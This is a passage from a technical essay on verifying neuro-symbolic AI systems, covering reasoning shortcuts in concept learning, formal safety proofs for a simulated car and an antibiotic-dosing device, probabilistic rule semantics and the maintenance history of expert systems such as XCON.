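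Suppose someone then reuses the network in an ambulance and adds an exception that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When a person is on the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. When the light is actually red and the road is empty, the ambulance waits. A solver would still confirm that the new rules never allow "go" with a pedestrian present. The 2023 paper makes the same point with an ambulance, and its network merged the two concepts by classifying pedestrians as red lights.

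### Counting shortcuts

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview they last revised in August 2026, explain how to count shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Let *g* be a true combination of concepts and *β*(*g*) the answer that the rules give for it. A deterministic shortcut is a map *α* from true combinations to reported ones, other than the correct map, such that

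*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

For R1 and R2, "neither" can only map to itself, because it is the only combination that leads to "go". The other three all lead to "stop", so each can map to any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. With a third reason to stop, seven combinations lead to "stop" and there are 7^7 = 823,543 maps.

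This is awkward for safety because cautious rule bases tend to have many independent reasons for the same safe action, and such rules leave a network the most freedom to mix up the reasons. They also make some concepts harder to learn than others. A network learns nothing about pedestrians from an example with a pedestrian at a red light, since the red light already explains the stop. The overview describes a similar imbalance in a task where the answer is the larger of two digits. If all digits are equally common, the answer is 9 in 19% of pairs and 0 in only 1%, so the network gets far more evidence about nines than about zeros.

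The number of shortcuts falls if no part of the network receives the whole image. If the car has one detector that receives only the part of the image with the traffic light and another that receives only the crossing, the first can't respond to pedestrians, and no shortcut remains for R1 and R2. Separate detectors don't always suffice, though. If the task is to tell whether two handwritten bits differ, a network that reads each bit separately can still read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 without changing the answer.

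The overview gives conditions under which, if the count is zero, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts. The main ones are that the image determines the true concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the network can't improve its fit by spreading probability over concept combinations with different answers. Many probabilistic systems meet the last condition. But no trained network fits perfectly, and the guarantee weakens quickly as errors appear. For tasks such as adding two digits with one shared digit reader, the known bound on the concept error grows with the square root of the answer error. If 1% of sums are wrong, the bound allows about 10% of digits to be wrong, up to a constant factor.

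### A solver check, and what it found

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) finds shortcuts with an answer set program much like the one for finding conflicts. The program generates every assignment of concepts to the network's outputs, then discards the intended assignment and any that violate a constraint. Each remaining assignment is a shortcut. A quicker test that only swaps pairs of concepts would miss some shortcuts. For example, if three outputs must follow each other in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0, swapping any two breaks the constraint, but shifting all three by one still satisfies it.

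They ran the program on eight benchmark tasks. The four whose names begin with MNIST use handwritten digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR are visual logic puzzles, and the two OIA tasks are about driving. A repair procedure then fixed the meaning of one output at a time until no shortcut remained.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if outputs may share a concept | Shortcuts if each concept is used once | Outputs fixed by repair |
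|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

The search took about half a second at most, although the problem is hard in the worst case. The two zeros are somewhat doubtful because they depend on the assumption that the network uses each concept exactly once, which training on answers alone doesn't enforce.

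Fixing one or two outputs was enough for the digit tasks, but the repair had to fix all 21 for BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images. In effect, somebody would have to teach the network every concept directly. The driving figures may be too pessimistic, because Takemura and colleagues built the constraints for the tasks without digits from only two to eight synthetic samples each. More data can only remove shortcuts, and this table doesn't show how many would remain with the full dataset. Their procedure fixes a new output at every step, so it should finish within 21 steps. Its failure on SDD-OIA therefore looks more like an implementation problem than a result of the general difficulty of repair, which is their explanation.

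### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to label the concepts. In the worst case, every combination of concepts needs a label, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have 2^21 combinations, or about 2.1 million. The overview lists ten kinds of remedy. Concept labels prevented all shortcuts on the digit tasks and both logic puzzles, but not on BDD-OIA. The three other remedies that researchers had tried on BDD-OIA didn't prevent all shortcuts either.

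Labelling only a few examples of each concept takes less work. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a simple case in which two digits between 1 and 9 add up to 10. Nine pairs are possible, and the paper uses one labelled image per digit to choose among them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also compares new images with a small set of labelled ones, called prototypes, and shows that this greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if the images of each concept form a cluster in the network's internal representation. Images of handwritten sevens probably do, but it is less clear that images of obstacles do, since an obstacle could be a fallen tree or a pram.

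Additional tasks can also fix the meaning of concepts, but it is easy to choose the wrong ones. In the overview's example, a network is given images of 4 and 5 with their sum, 9, and images of 3 and 2 with their sum, 5. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the right sum and product, 9 and 20, so the overview is wrong to claim that asking for both leaves only the correct reading. Also asking whether the first digit is larger than the second does rule out every wrong reading. So do two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, without any new kind of question. People should leave this search to a solver, since even experts on shortcuts can overlook one in a set of two examples.

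Another option is to add background knowledge. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found that an ontology helps only if it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave open. For the car, one could add the rule that a light is never both red and green. If the network must also report green lights correctly, it can then no longer report a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. But if only the action counts, the network can report "red, no pedestrian" for that scene and the car will still correctly stop.

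Remedies that use no labels are less reliable. One makes the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, which exposes a network that has merged two digits but not one that has swapped them. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports that both this remedy and one that spreads predictions more evenly over the concepts fail on harder benchmarks. A large vision model could supply labels cheaply, but according to the overview, such models mislabel even basic concepts, though newer ones may do so less often.

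Detecting a swap takes much less work than preventing every possible one. A few labelled scenes with a pedestrian at a green light would expose the network in the table above, because it is wrong about all of them. The tester has to score the concepts as well as the final answers, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) does when it compares systems by how well they classify single digits. Detecting a shortcut that affects only a rare combination of concepts would still require a test scene with that combination.

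### When the facts have probabilities

Neural networks usually output a number with each concept, like the certainty factors that the old checkers excluded. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties *x* and *y*, MYCIN gave the conclusion a certainty of *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so two copies of one rule with certainty 0.6 gave 0.84.

Probabilistic logic avoids this when the uncertainty lies in the concepts. Each combination of concepts has a probability and either leads to "stop" or doesn't, so a second copy of a rule changes nothing. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth instead, and the result depends on the formula used for "or". One common formula, *a* + *b* − *ab*, again turns two copies of 0.6 into 0.84. Another takes the larger value, so the result stays at 0.6. According to the overview, this is a general weakness of fuzzy logic, since two rules that are equivalent in ordinary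 logic can have different fuzzy versions. Chiatti and colleagues therefore count such relaxed rules as only soft assurances.

"Conflict" needs a new definition too. Take the original driving rules at an amber light. The network gives a probability of 0.6 that there is a pedestrian, and otherwise the road is empty. It gives a probability of 0.5 that there is a siren. "Stop" therefore has probability 0.6 and "go" 0.5. How often both hold depends on how the two concepts are related:

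| Relation between pedestrian and siren | Both "stop" and "go" | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| they coincide as rarely as possible | 0.1 | 0 |
| they are independent | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| they coincide as often as possible | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Because 0.6 and 0.5 add up to more than 1, the two conclusions must sometimes hold together, so they conflict. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 would not be enough to prove a conflict, since the system might be unsure which of two exclusive actions is right. The three most common fuzzy formulas for "and" happen to give the same three values, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, for "stop and go". Choosing one of these formulas therefore means making an unstated assumption about how often sirens and pedestrians coincide.

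Most systems treat concepts as independent, given the image, because this makes the computation much faster. It can also make a system overconfident. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the network is 90% sure of each. Under independence, the probability that the car must stop is 99%. If the same fog makes both doubtful, the true probability may be no higher than 90%.

Assuming that concepts are independent also hides shortcuts. Suppose training has given the network no way to tell whether a hazard is a red light or a pedestrian. An accurate output would give each possibility a probability of 0.5 and rule out "neither". If the concepts are treated as independent, those probabilities leave a 0.25 probability of "neither", in which case the car would go. Training penalises that, so it pushes the network to become certain of at least one concept. *A homotopy-type-theoretic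 generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the general result: the network settles on one of several indistinguishable meanings without evidence for choosing it. A high probability for "red light" may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice made during training.

Some newer methods try to show which concepts are uncertain. One, called bears, trains an ensemble of five to ten networks and encourages them to find different shortcuts. The networks then agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians, so people can see which concepts to distrust or label first. The overview reports good results, but the method requires training several networks. A later method, NeSyDM, trains a single network that can represent dependencies between concepts, and it did at least as well.

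### Which of the old checks still work

The checks for conflicts and gaps remain valid when the facts are probabilistic. If no permitted environment leads to both "stop" and "go", the probability of both is zero whatever the network outputs, as long as it assigns no probability to combinations that the declarations exclude. With the repaired rules and the same amber light, "go" has probability 0.2 and "stop" 0.8 if the concepts are independent, and the two add up to 1 however the siren and the pedestrian are related. A proof that "pedestrian" excludes "go" also remains valid. All of this requires the rules to run when the system is in use, rather than only shaping a penalty during training.

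These checks don't cover how the system turns probabilities into an action. A common method is to pick the most likely one. Suppose the light is green, there is no siren, and the road is empty except for a possible pedestrian, with probability 0.3. "Go" then has a probability of 0.7, so the car goes. It breaks no rule but has a 30% chance of hitting someone. To be safe, the car would have to stop at a far lower probability of a pedestrian, and a checker can't derive that threshold from the rules. The threshold, too, can be wrong without causing any anomaly, like the numerical faults that both checkers missed in the Savoie study.

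Checking for redundancy can do harm. Suppose the builder adds a radar and a new rule, R8: if the radar reports an obstacle and the camera reports none, then stop. The declarations exclude this combination because they describe the world, where an obstacle is either there or not. Under the declarations, R8 can never fire, so a checker reports it as redundant, and the builder deletes the only rule that protects pedestrians from the camera's mistakes.

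The declarations should instead describe what the sensors may report, including reports that contradict each other. A checker will then find that R8 conflicts with R3 and R4, and the builder has to decide which takes priority. If R8 takes priority and the radar also misses 2% of pedestrians, independently of the camera, both sensors miss the same person in 1 encounter out of 2,500. The chance of at least one such miss in 50 encounters falls from 64% to about 2%. If everything that makes the camera miss a pedestrian also makes the radar miss them, the chance stays at 64%.

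## Can a safety property of the whole hybrid system be proved?

A safety property of the whole hybrid system can be proved if the system is small and the proof may rest on assumptions about the sensors and the world. Researchers have proved one for a simulated car in a crosswind and for a simulated device that doses an antibiotic, but not for a car that has to recognise pedestrians. In the two successful cases the network receives measured quantities, such as a position in metres, whereas a network that recognises pedestrians receives pixels. This difference in input matters more than the size of the network or the number of rules.

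### What expert-system researchers tried to prove

People who checked expert systems could aim for the absence of anomalies, for a safety property, or for full correctness, meaning that the program does everything its specification requires. Most checked only for anomalies. Meseguer and Preece (1995), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems with Formal Specifications*, compared a consistency check to a check that a numerical program never produces a number too large to store. Either check can succeed even if every answer is wrong. They wanted proofs of properties specific to the field in which the system is used. Their medical examples include the ban on overdoses and a requirement that a diagnostic program not ignore a potentially fatal cause, even an unlikely one.

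Such a proof needs a formal specification, which describes the required behaviour in a language with exact rules of meaning. Several such languages existed, and developers who could not specify a whole system could at least write "mini-models" of particular aspects, which may be enough for a safety property. But Meseguer and Preece knew of no one who had used formal specifications to check expert systems in practice. Three years later, Preece still found few documented cases of anyone proving that an expert system met its users' requirements. Writing a specification could take more time and money than a project had, and developers could rarely be sure that it stated the users' needs completely and correctly.

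Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) formally defined consistency, and Rushby and Crow used the NASA backpack program to explore how to verify properties related to safety. Waldinger and Stickel (1992), in *Proving Properties Of Rule-Based Systems*, turned rules into axioms and posed each desired property as a conjecture for a theorem prover. They also wrote axioms for how the rule language operates, so their proofs covered some of the engine's behaviour. By 2001, proofs about a modest rule base took little computing time. Sinz (2001) proved properties about loops in a set of 41 rules in under a second, and found three errors where rules overlapped.

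### The argument, line by line

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, put the proof for a hybrid system into one formula. Let *N* be the network, *S* the ordinary software around it, *W* a model of the world, and Φ the safety property of the whole. The verifier picks a property ψ that concerns the network alone, and proves two things:

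ψ(*N*), and for every *f*, if ψ(*f*) then Φ(*W*(*S*(*f*))).

The second part is the claim that any component with property ψ would make the system safe, and it doesn't refer to the actual network. A solver built for neural networks can therefore prove the first part, while people prove the second in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

For the toy car with its repaired rules, the argument looks like this:

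1. Rules: whenever the reported object is "pedestrian", the running program does not yield "go".
2. Network: for every image in a stated set *X*, the network reports "pedestrian".
3. Surrounding system: whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the camera delivers an image from *X*, and the car stops in time unless the program yields "go".
4. Conclusion: the car never hits a pedestrian on the crossing.

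Line 4 follows only if lines 1 to 3 hold. The solver's proof about the rules covers most of line 1, but someone still has to show that the engine applies the rules as the solver did.

In practice each line holds only most of the time. Let *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃ be the events that line 1, 2 or 3 fails during one encounter with a pedestrian. If none of them occurs there is no accident, so every accident involves at least one of them, and

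*P*(accident) ≤ *P*(*F*₁) + *P*(*F*₂) + *P*(*F*₃).

This holds even if the failures are related, for example because low sun confuses the network and also produces images outside *X*. The sum may be too pessimistic, because it counts an encounter twice if two lines fail and includes failures that do no harm, such as missing a pedestrian at a red light.

Suppose the engine misapplies the rules in one encounter in a million, the network misses 2% of pedestrians in *X*, and line 3 fails once in a thousand encounters. The sum is about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the network. Proving that the engine always applies the rules correctly would lower the sum by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Line 3 alone fails five times as often as the limit of 1 in 5,000 in the earlier example of 50 encounters.

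A proof of line 2 would reduce the largest term to zero, but how much that helps depends on *X*. If *X* contains only images almost identical to one of a thousand test photographs, nearly every real image lies outside it. Line 3 then fails nearly every time and the sum is close to 1, so the proof has only moved the uncertainty from line 2 to line 3. A claim that a network is "verified" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of real inputs the proof covers.

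Some failures are not random. If the property in line 1 is the wrong one, it is wrong in every encounter, and any probability that it is wrong can only reflect people's confidence in the reviewers.

### How a solver proves something about a network

A test runs a network on one input at a time. A verifier takes a whole region of inputs and computes limits on what the network can output anywhere in it. A network with two inputs is enough to show how. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the brightness of two pixels, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and let the network compute

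*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The network reports "pedestrian" if *y* is positive. The sum of the two pixels lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so *h*₁ is at least 0.3. Their difference is at most 0.2, so *h*₂ is at most 0.2. Therefore *y* is at least 0.1, and the network reports "pedestrian" for all the infinitely many inputs in the region. This method is called interval bound propagation.

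Now let the pixels range from 0.35 to 0.65. The same steps give *h*₁ ≥ 0.2 and *h*₂ ≤ 0.3, so the lower limit for *y* is −0.1 and the proof fails. The network is still right everywhere in the region, because the true minimum of *y* is 0.2. The calculated limit is too low because the method combined the lowest *h*₁, which needs two dark pixels, with the highest *h*₂, which needs one bright and one dark. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. A failed proof of this kind is not evidence that the network is unsafe.

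Exact solvers such as Marabou avoid the problem by treating each neuron as a formula with two cases. The neuron outputs its weighted sum if that is positive, and zero otherwise. As with the queries about rules, the solver then either finds a counterexample, which here is an input in the region that violates the property, or proves that there is none. With *n* neurons there can be 2^*n* combinations of cases. Solvers rule out many of them early, but the solving time can still grow very quickly as *n* increases.

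### A car in a crosswind

In their earlier paper on the specification language Vehicle, first circulated in 2024, Daggitt and colleagues worked through the complete argument for the car that steers against a crosswind. The road is 6 metres wide. The wind may shift by up to 1 unit at each time step, and the position sensor may be off by up to 0.25 metres. The network takes the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y* and outputs *c*, a change in sideways velocity.

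Some algebra on their model shows where the network's property comes from. The car's next position, measured from the middle of the road, is

*c* + 2*x* − *y* + *e*,

where *e* combines the new wind shift with the errors in the two readings. It can be at most 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.75. If the network always keeps *c* + 2*x* − *y* between −1.25 and 1.25, the car is less than 3 metres from the middle after the step, so it is still on the road. The same reasoning then applies to the next step, and the next. The car never leaves the road, however long it drives.

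So ψ is the statement that *c* + 2*x* − *y* stays within those limits for all readings up to 3.25 metres from the middle. Marabou can check it because it involves only sums. The assumptions are also easy to see. If the sensor could be off by 0.5 metres, *e* could reach 2.5, and the same network would be guaranteed to stay only within 3.75 metres, which is past the edge of the road.

The two proofs are hard to join in practice because the proof about the car is in metres, while the network takes inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A reading of 3.25 metres, for example, reaches the network as 0.90625. If someone writes the property once for the proof assistant and again for the solver, the two versions may not match, and the mismatch would be hard to notice in a network with thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to join the proofs the embedding gap.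 Vehicle lets the user write the property once, in metres. Its compiler translates the property into queries for Marabou, a penalty for training, and a statement for the proof assistant. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof is no longer valid if someone retrains the network.

Vehicle accepts only properties that Marabou can handle, which excludes formulas that multiply unknowns together. The solver treats real numbers as exact, while computers round them, and this mismatch has undermined some verifiers' results. Daggitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their car is a toy example, with a three-layer controller and no obstacles on the road.

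### A device that doses an antibiotic

The follow-up work from 2026 is more ambitious. Vehicle can now export to four proof assistants, and Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind result in each. Their paper and *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) also describe a proof for a simulated device that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. The device's neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

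The property ψ requires that the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose never exceeds the limit. If the limit is 40 units and the blood already contains 25, the new dose may add no more than 15 at its peak. By the time of the next dose, the concentration from all earlier doses is falling, so the same reasoning applies to every dose and the guarantee holds however long treatment lasts. Tools that follow a network and its surroundings forward step by step usually can't give such a guarantee, because their approximation errors build up.

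Marabou confirmed ψ for a range of patients, including ages 18 to 89 and weights of 50 to 100 kilograms. The rest of the proof takes about 1,200 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. Daggitt and colleagues believe the whole proof is the first of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant for a device whose surroundings change continuously.

Most of the remaining risk lies in line 3, the surrounding system. The model treats the body as a single tank of blood. It also assumes that the patient swallows the dose, but hospitals give vancomycin by drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The Rocq proof covers any rates of absorption and elimination within its conditions, but the solver must be rerun for each set of values. Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the result. Nobody has evaluated whether the network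 treats patients well. Sirman and colleagues built it only to show that a network could satisfy ψ.

The theorem itself has a gap too. It allows a patient to start treatment with some of the drug already in the blood, and the network takes this into account when it chooses the first dose. But the formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the network gave, so for such a patient the theorem limits only part of the drug in the blood. A real device would measure all of it, so the repair is probably easy. Rocq could not detect the omission, because the theorem is true as written.

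### "Pedestrian" has no definition in pixels

For a network that works from camera images, even writing ψ down is difficult. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give the example of a car that must slow down for stop signs. Somebody would have to describe every possible stop sign, in every position and orientation, in terms of pixels. Anyone who could do that could use the description as a detector and would not need to train a network. Daggitt and colleagues accept this point and say that Vehicle is not easily applied to computer vision.

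Xie and colleagues use a second network in place of the definition. They train a "specification network" *g* to recognise stop signs, then try to prove that the car's network *f* slows the car whenever *g* detects one. If the proof succeeds, *f* can fail only on signs that *g* also misses, so the failure rate of *f* is no higher than the miss rate of *g*. This could be valuable under one arrangement they suggest, in which a regulator tests one specification network much more thoroughly than each manufacturer could test its own. But an accurate *g* is likely to be large, and the solver has to handle both networks at once. The proof can also still succeed when low sun makes both networks miss a sign, just as two translations of a law could agree because they shared a mistake.

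Their experiments used very small networks. For traffic signs, the images had 16 × 16 pixels, and in the main test *f* had three hidden layers of 12 neurons and *g* three of 5. The team ran 2,200 verification tasks on a computer with 8 GB of memory, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. The solver proved the property "if *g* recognises this sign, so does *f*" in all 50 traffic-sign tasks. In every other task, covering handwritten digits and two other properties, it found counterexamples, except for one task that ran out of time. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, and they attribute the 50 successes to the low resolution of the images. Another possible explanation is that *g* never outputs "yes", in which case the property is true of any *f*.

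Another answer is to start from photographs that people have already labelled, and prove that small changes to a photograph make no difference. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, did this for a driving system that reasons with probabilities. One network estimates the probability *r* of a red light and *c* of a car in front. Another estimates the probability *b* that the right action is to brake, and otherwise the car accelerates. The rule is to brake for a red light or a car in front, and the probability that the system obeys it is

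*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

The rules in this form are also arithmetic, so the team attached them to the networks' outputs and propagated intervals through the whole system at once. The resulting limits are approximate, because finding exact ones would take much more computation: with *n* concepts, there may be 2^*n* combinations of highest and lowest values to try. In a test with sums of five handwritten digits, the approximation proved 76.7% of cases, slightly fewer than the 78.3% proved when a solver handled the rules exactly.

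It was also fast. The driving system took about 0.09 seconds per image, while Marabou needed 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone. But Sirman and colleagues cite work in which Marabou handled 68 million nodes. As with Boeing's rule bases, size alone does not reliably predict running time.

For the driving system, which used two six-layer networks and dashcam images of 240 × 320 pixels, the share of test images with a proof fell quickly as the allowed change grew:

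| Largest change to any pixel | Images with a proof |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

An ordinary camera stores brightness in steps of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Even the largest change in the table is only a quarter of one step, so the proofs cover practically no pictures that such a camera could record except the test images. Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks specifically for verification would enlarge the regions substantially.

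The property is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the system's outputs only with each other. If the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates, *r* and *b* are both near 0. With no car in front, the formula then gives a probability near 1 that the system obeys the rule, so a system proved to have this property could still drive through a red light.

### Measuring what nobody can prove

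The remaining option is to measure how often perception goes wrong and use the result in the sum of failure probabilities. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose that every network that supplies facts should have a written contract stating the conditions under which it should work and what its outputs should satisfy under them. They add that a contract guarantees nothing by itself. One way to put numbers into the contract is a conformal bound, which uses a set of past errors to set a limit on the next one.

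Suppose a tester has *n* cases in which the true distance to a pedestrian is known, and sorts the network's errors from smallest to largest. A new case from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. The chance that its error is no larger than the *k*-th smallest is therefore at least

*k*/(*n* + 1).

If the 990th smallest error in 999 cases is 1.8 metres, there is at least a 99% probability that the next error will be at most 1.8 metres. This works for any network, whatever its size, and doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. The new case must come from the same conditions as the old ones.

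Like the average miss rate earlier, an average of 99% can hide much worse results in low sun. Zheng and colleagues point to recent work on bounds that depend on the state of the system. With separate bounds for different conditions, the rules could require a longer distance when the sun is low, but the tester would need enough labelled cases for each condition.

Proving safety over a long period is harder. The crosswind proof required a sensor that is never off by more than 0.25 metres. If that limit holds for only 99% of readings and the car takes ten readings a second, the failure probabilities add up to 100% after ten seconds. To keep the sum within 1% over an hour, each of the 36,000 readings may fail with a probability of at most 1 in 3.6 million. A conformal bound that strict needs about 3.6 million labelled cases. The sum overstates the risk if bad readings cluster, but a smaller figure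 would require an assumption about how they cluster, which would also have to be justified.

Designers can sometimes state a safety property without using the word "pedestrian". Daggitt and colleagues argue in the Vehicle paper that the challenge is to build systems whose safety-critical properties can be proved, while the networks optimise everything else. For example, a car could brake for any solid object that its radar measures within stopping distance. The safety property would then concern speeds and distances, much as the one for loading aircraft concerned their centre of gravity. But the car would also brake for a cardboard box, and it would not react to a child who is about to run into the road. Any calculation of the system's safety would also still have to include the radar's error rate.

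None of these replies overcomes the objection to proof. Nobody has proved that a network recognises pedestrians in every image a car may encounter, and it is hard to see how anyone could without the missing definition. The objection still allows an upper limit on the risk, but that limit can be no more reliable than the data behind the network's term. Chiatti and colleagues reach a similar view of network verification in general, where guarantees often depend on simplified assumptions or large amounts of computation.

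### When AI writes the proofs

Few people proved anything about expert systems, partly because writing proofs took so much labour. That labour is disappearing, because AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a language model that works with symbolic tools on proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel. In one short proof, the model suggested how to divide the problem into cases, and an automatic prover helped to finish it. In a much longer proof, about the code that handles faults, the model wrote every step. A wrong step wastes only time, because the proof assistant rejects it. Rules written by a language model lack this safeguard, so a plausible mistake in them can pass every check.

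Sirman and colleagues list the time that such work takes as a limitation of their method. If a machine can write the 1,200 lines of Rocq, proving the second part of Daggitt and colleagues' formula will take people little effort. The first part benefits less. AI may help people find a better ψ or build faster solvers, but the solver still has to cover every input in the region, which is harder for a larger network. No proof can establish how often the camera delivers an image outside *X* or how often the brakes act too late, so people have to measure those rates.

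The main bottleneck is therefore stating the right property and gathering evidence that its assumptions hold. Zheng and colleagues consider specification an open problem. They would let language models propose specifications but would not trust them to validate their own proposals.

Proofs that need little effort can at least help people test a specification before they rely on it. An expert can list simple facts that should follow from the model and use a machine to prove or refute each one. For the dosing device, one such fact is that the total concentration at the start of treatment equals the concentration already in the patient's blood. In the published model the total is zero then, so trying to prove this fact would have immediately shown that the model left out the drug already in the blood.

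## What went wrong when rule bases were changed, and does it recur?

A proof covers only the version of a system that was analysed, and most useful systems change. Owners of expert systems repeatedly edited the rules to keep up with new products, laws and medical opinion, and some rule bases became very hard to change even though they worked well. A neuro-symbolic system also contains a neural network, and retraining it can change what the system does even when the rules stay the same.

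### XCON: a program that worked and was hard to change

XCON, originally called R1, configured VAX computers for their manufacturer, Digital. It took a customer's order, worked out what had to change for the computer to function, and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together (McDermott, 1980, *R1*). According to a set of university lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy, and it saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year.

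Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it became increasingly difficult to change.

Accuracy only measures how well a program handles today's orders. The difficulty of a change depends on how many other rules a maintainer has to understand first. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that when an engine chooses among competing rules, nobody can judge a rule in isolation, because its effect depends on the others. If just one edit in a thousand breaks something elsewhere, 3,100 edits a year will cause three breaks on average, with about a 95% chance of at least one. A good team finds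 and repairs them, so maintenance work can increase for years before accuracy falls.

Much of the pressure to change rule bases came from outside the development team. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of its product knowledge changed each year. They built a similar program for AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast. For them, the main problem was that they couldn't choose when to make the changes, since a configurator that can't handle a new product is of little use to the people selling it.

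Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit"), and began writing XCON's successor in it. Wright and colleagues describe part of the effort as dividing the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise, because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person. A later paper, *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, also replaced an engine's hidden preferences among rules with explicit control, to make a rule's effect easier to predict.

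Modules can reduce how much someone has to read before making a change, though not the number of changes. If 6,200 rules fell into 20 equal modules, a maintainer would have to know 310 of them. This works only if a change in one module rarely affects another.

How much RIME helped is unclear. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while Digital was still writing the new version. Five years later, Bench-Capon and Coenen mentioned the "ever growing team maintaining XCON" but gave no figures. XCON is therefore good evidence that a successful rule base can become hard to change, but weak evidence on whether RIME made changes easier.

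*EARLY EXPERT-SYSTEMS* (Gill, 1995) found that commercial expert systems fell into disuse mainly for managerial reasons, not because of technical or economic failure, so it would be wrong to blame maintenance for most of the losses. Gill used a telephone survey to trace systems from a 1987 catalogue. Most fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The managerial reasons included users who didn't accept the system, developers who left, and trouble moving from development to maintenance. Managerial and maintenance problems overlap, since a developer who leaves may be the only person who knows why a rule is there.

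In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002), the developers recall two Nokia systems that were hard to maintain. One was a program for designing radio circuits, whose rules were easy to prototype but very hard to keep up to date. Only its graphical interface survived. The other, MATIAS, used a few thousand rules to analyse farm loan applications, and a Finnish bank put it into production despite the difficulty of maintaining it.

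### A half-finished revision

An unfinished edit can leave a rule base that gives the right answers until the next edit. In DISPLAN, the British health-care planner, Preece and Shinghal found these three rules:

- If the patient is lucid, there is no problem with the patient's mental state.
- If the patient is lucid, an assessment of mental state is irrelevant.
- If the assessment of any category is irrelevant, there is no problem in that category.

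COVER reported the first rule, which the second and third together make redundant. It was left over because the builders had introduced the notion of an irrelevant assessment without revising the whole rule base to use it.

At that point the rule did no harm. But if the hospital later decides that lucid patients with a recent head injury do need an assessment, and somebody adds this exception to the second rule, the first rule will still conclude that these patients have no problem. It will no longer be redundant, because no other rule reaches that conclusion for them, so the checker will stop reporting it just when it starts to do harm. This is a strong argument for running the checks after every edit, and for treating a harmless redundancy as a possible sign of unfinished work.

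### When the law changes and the rules don't

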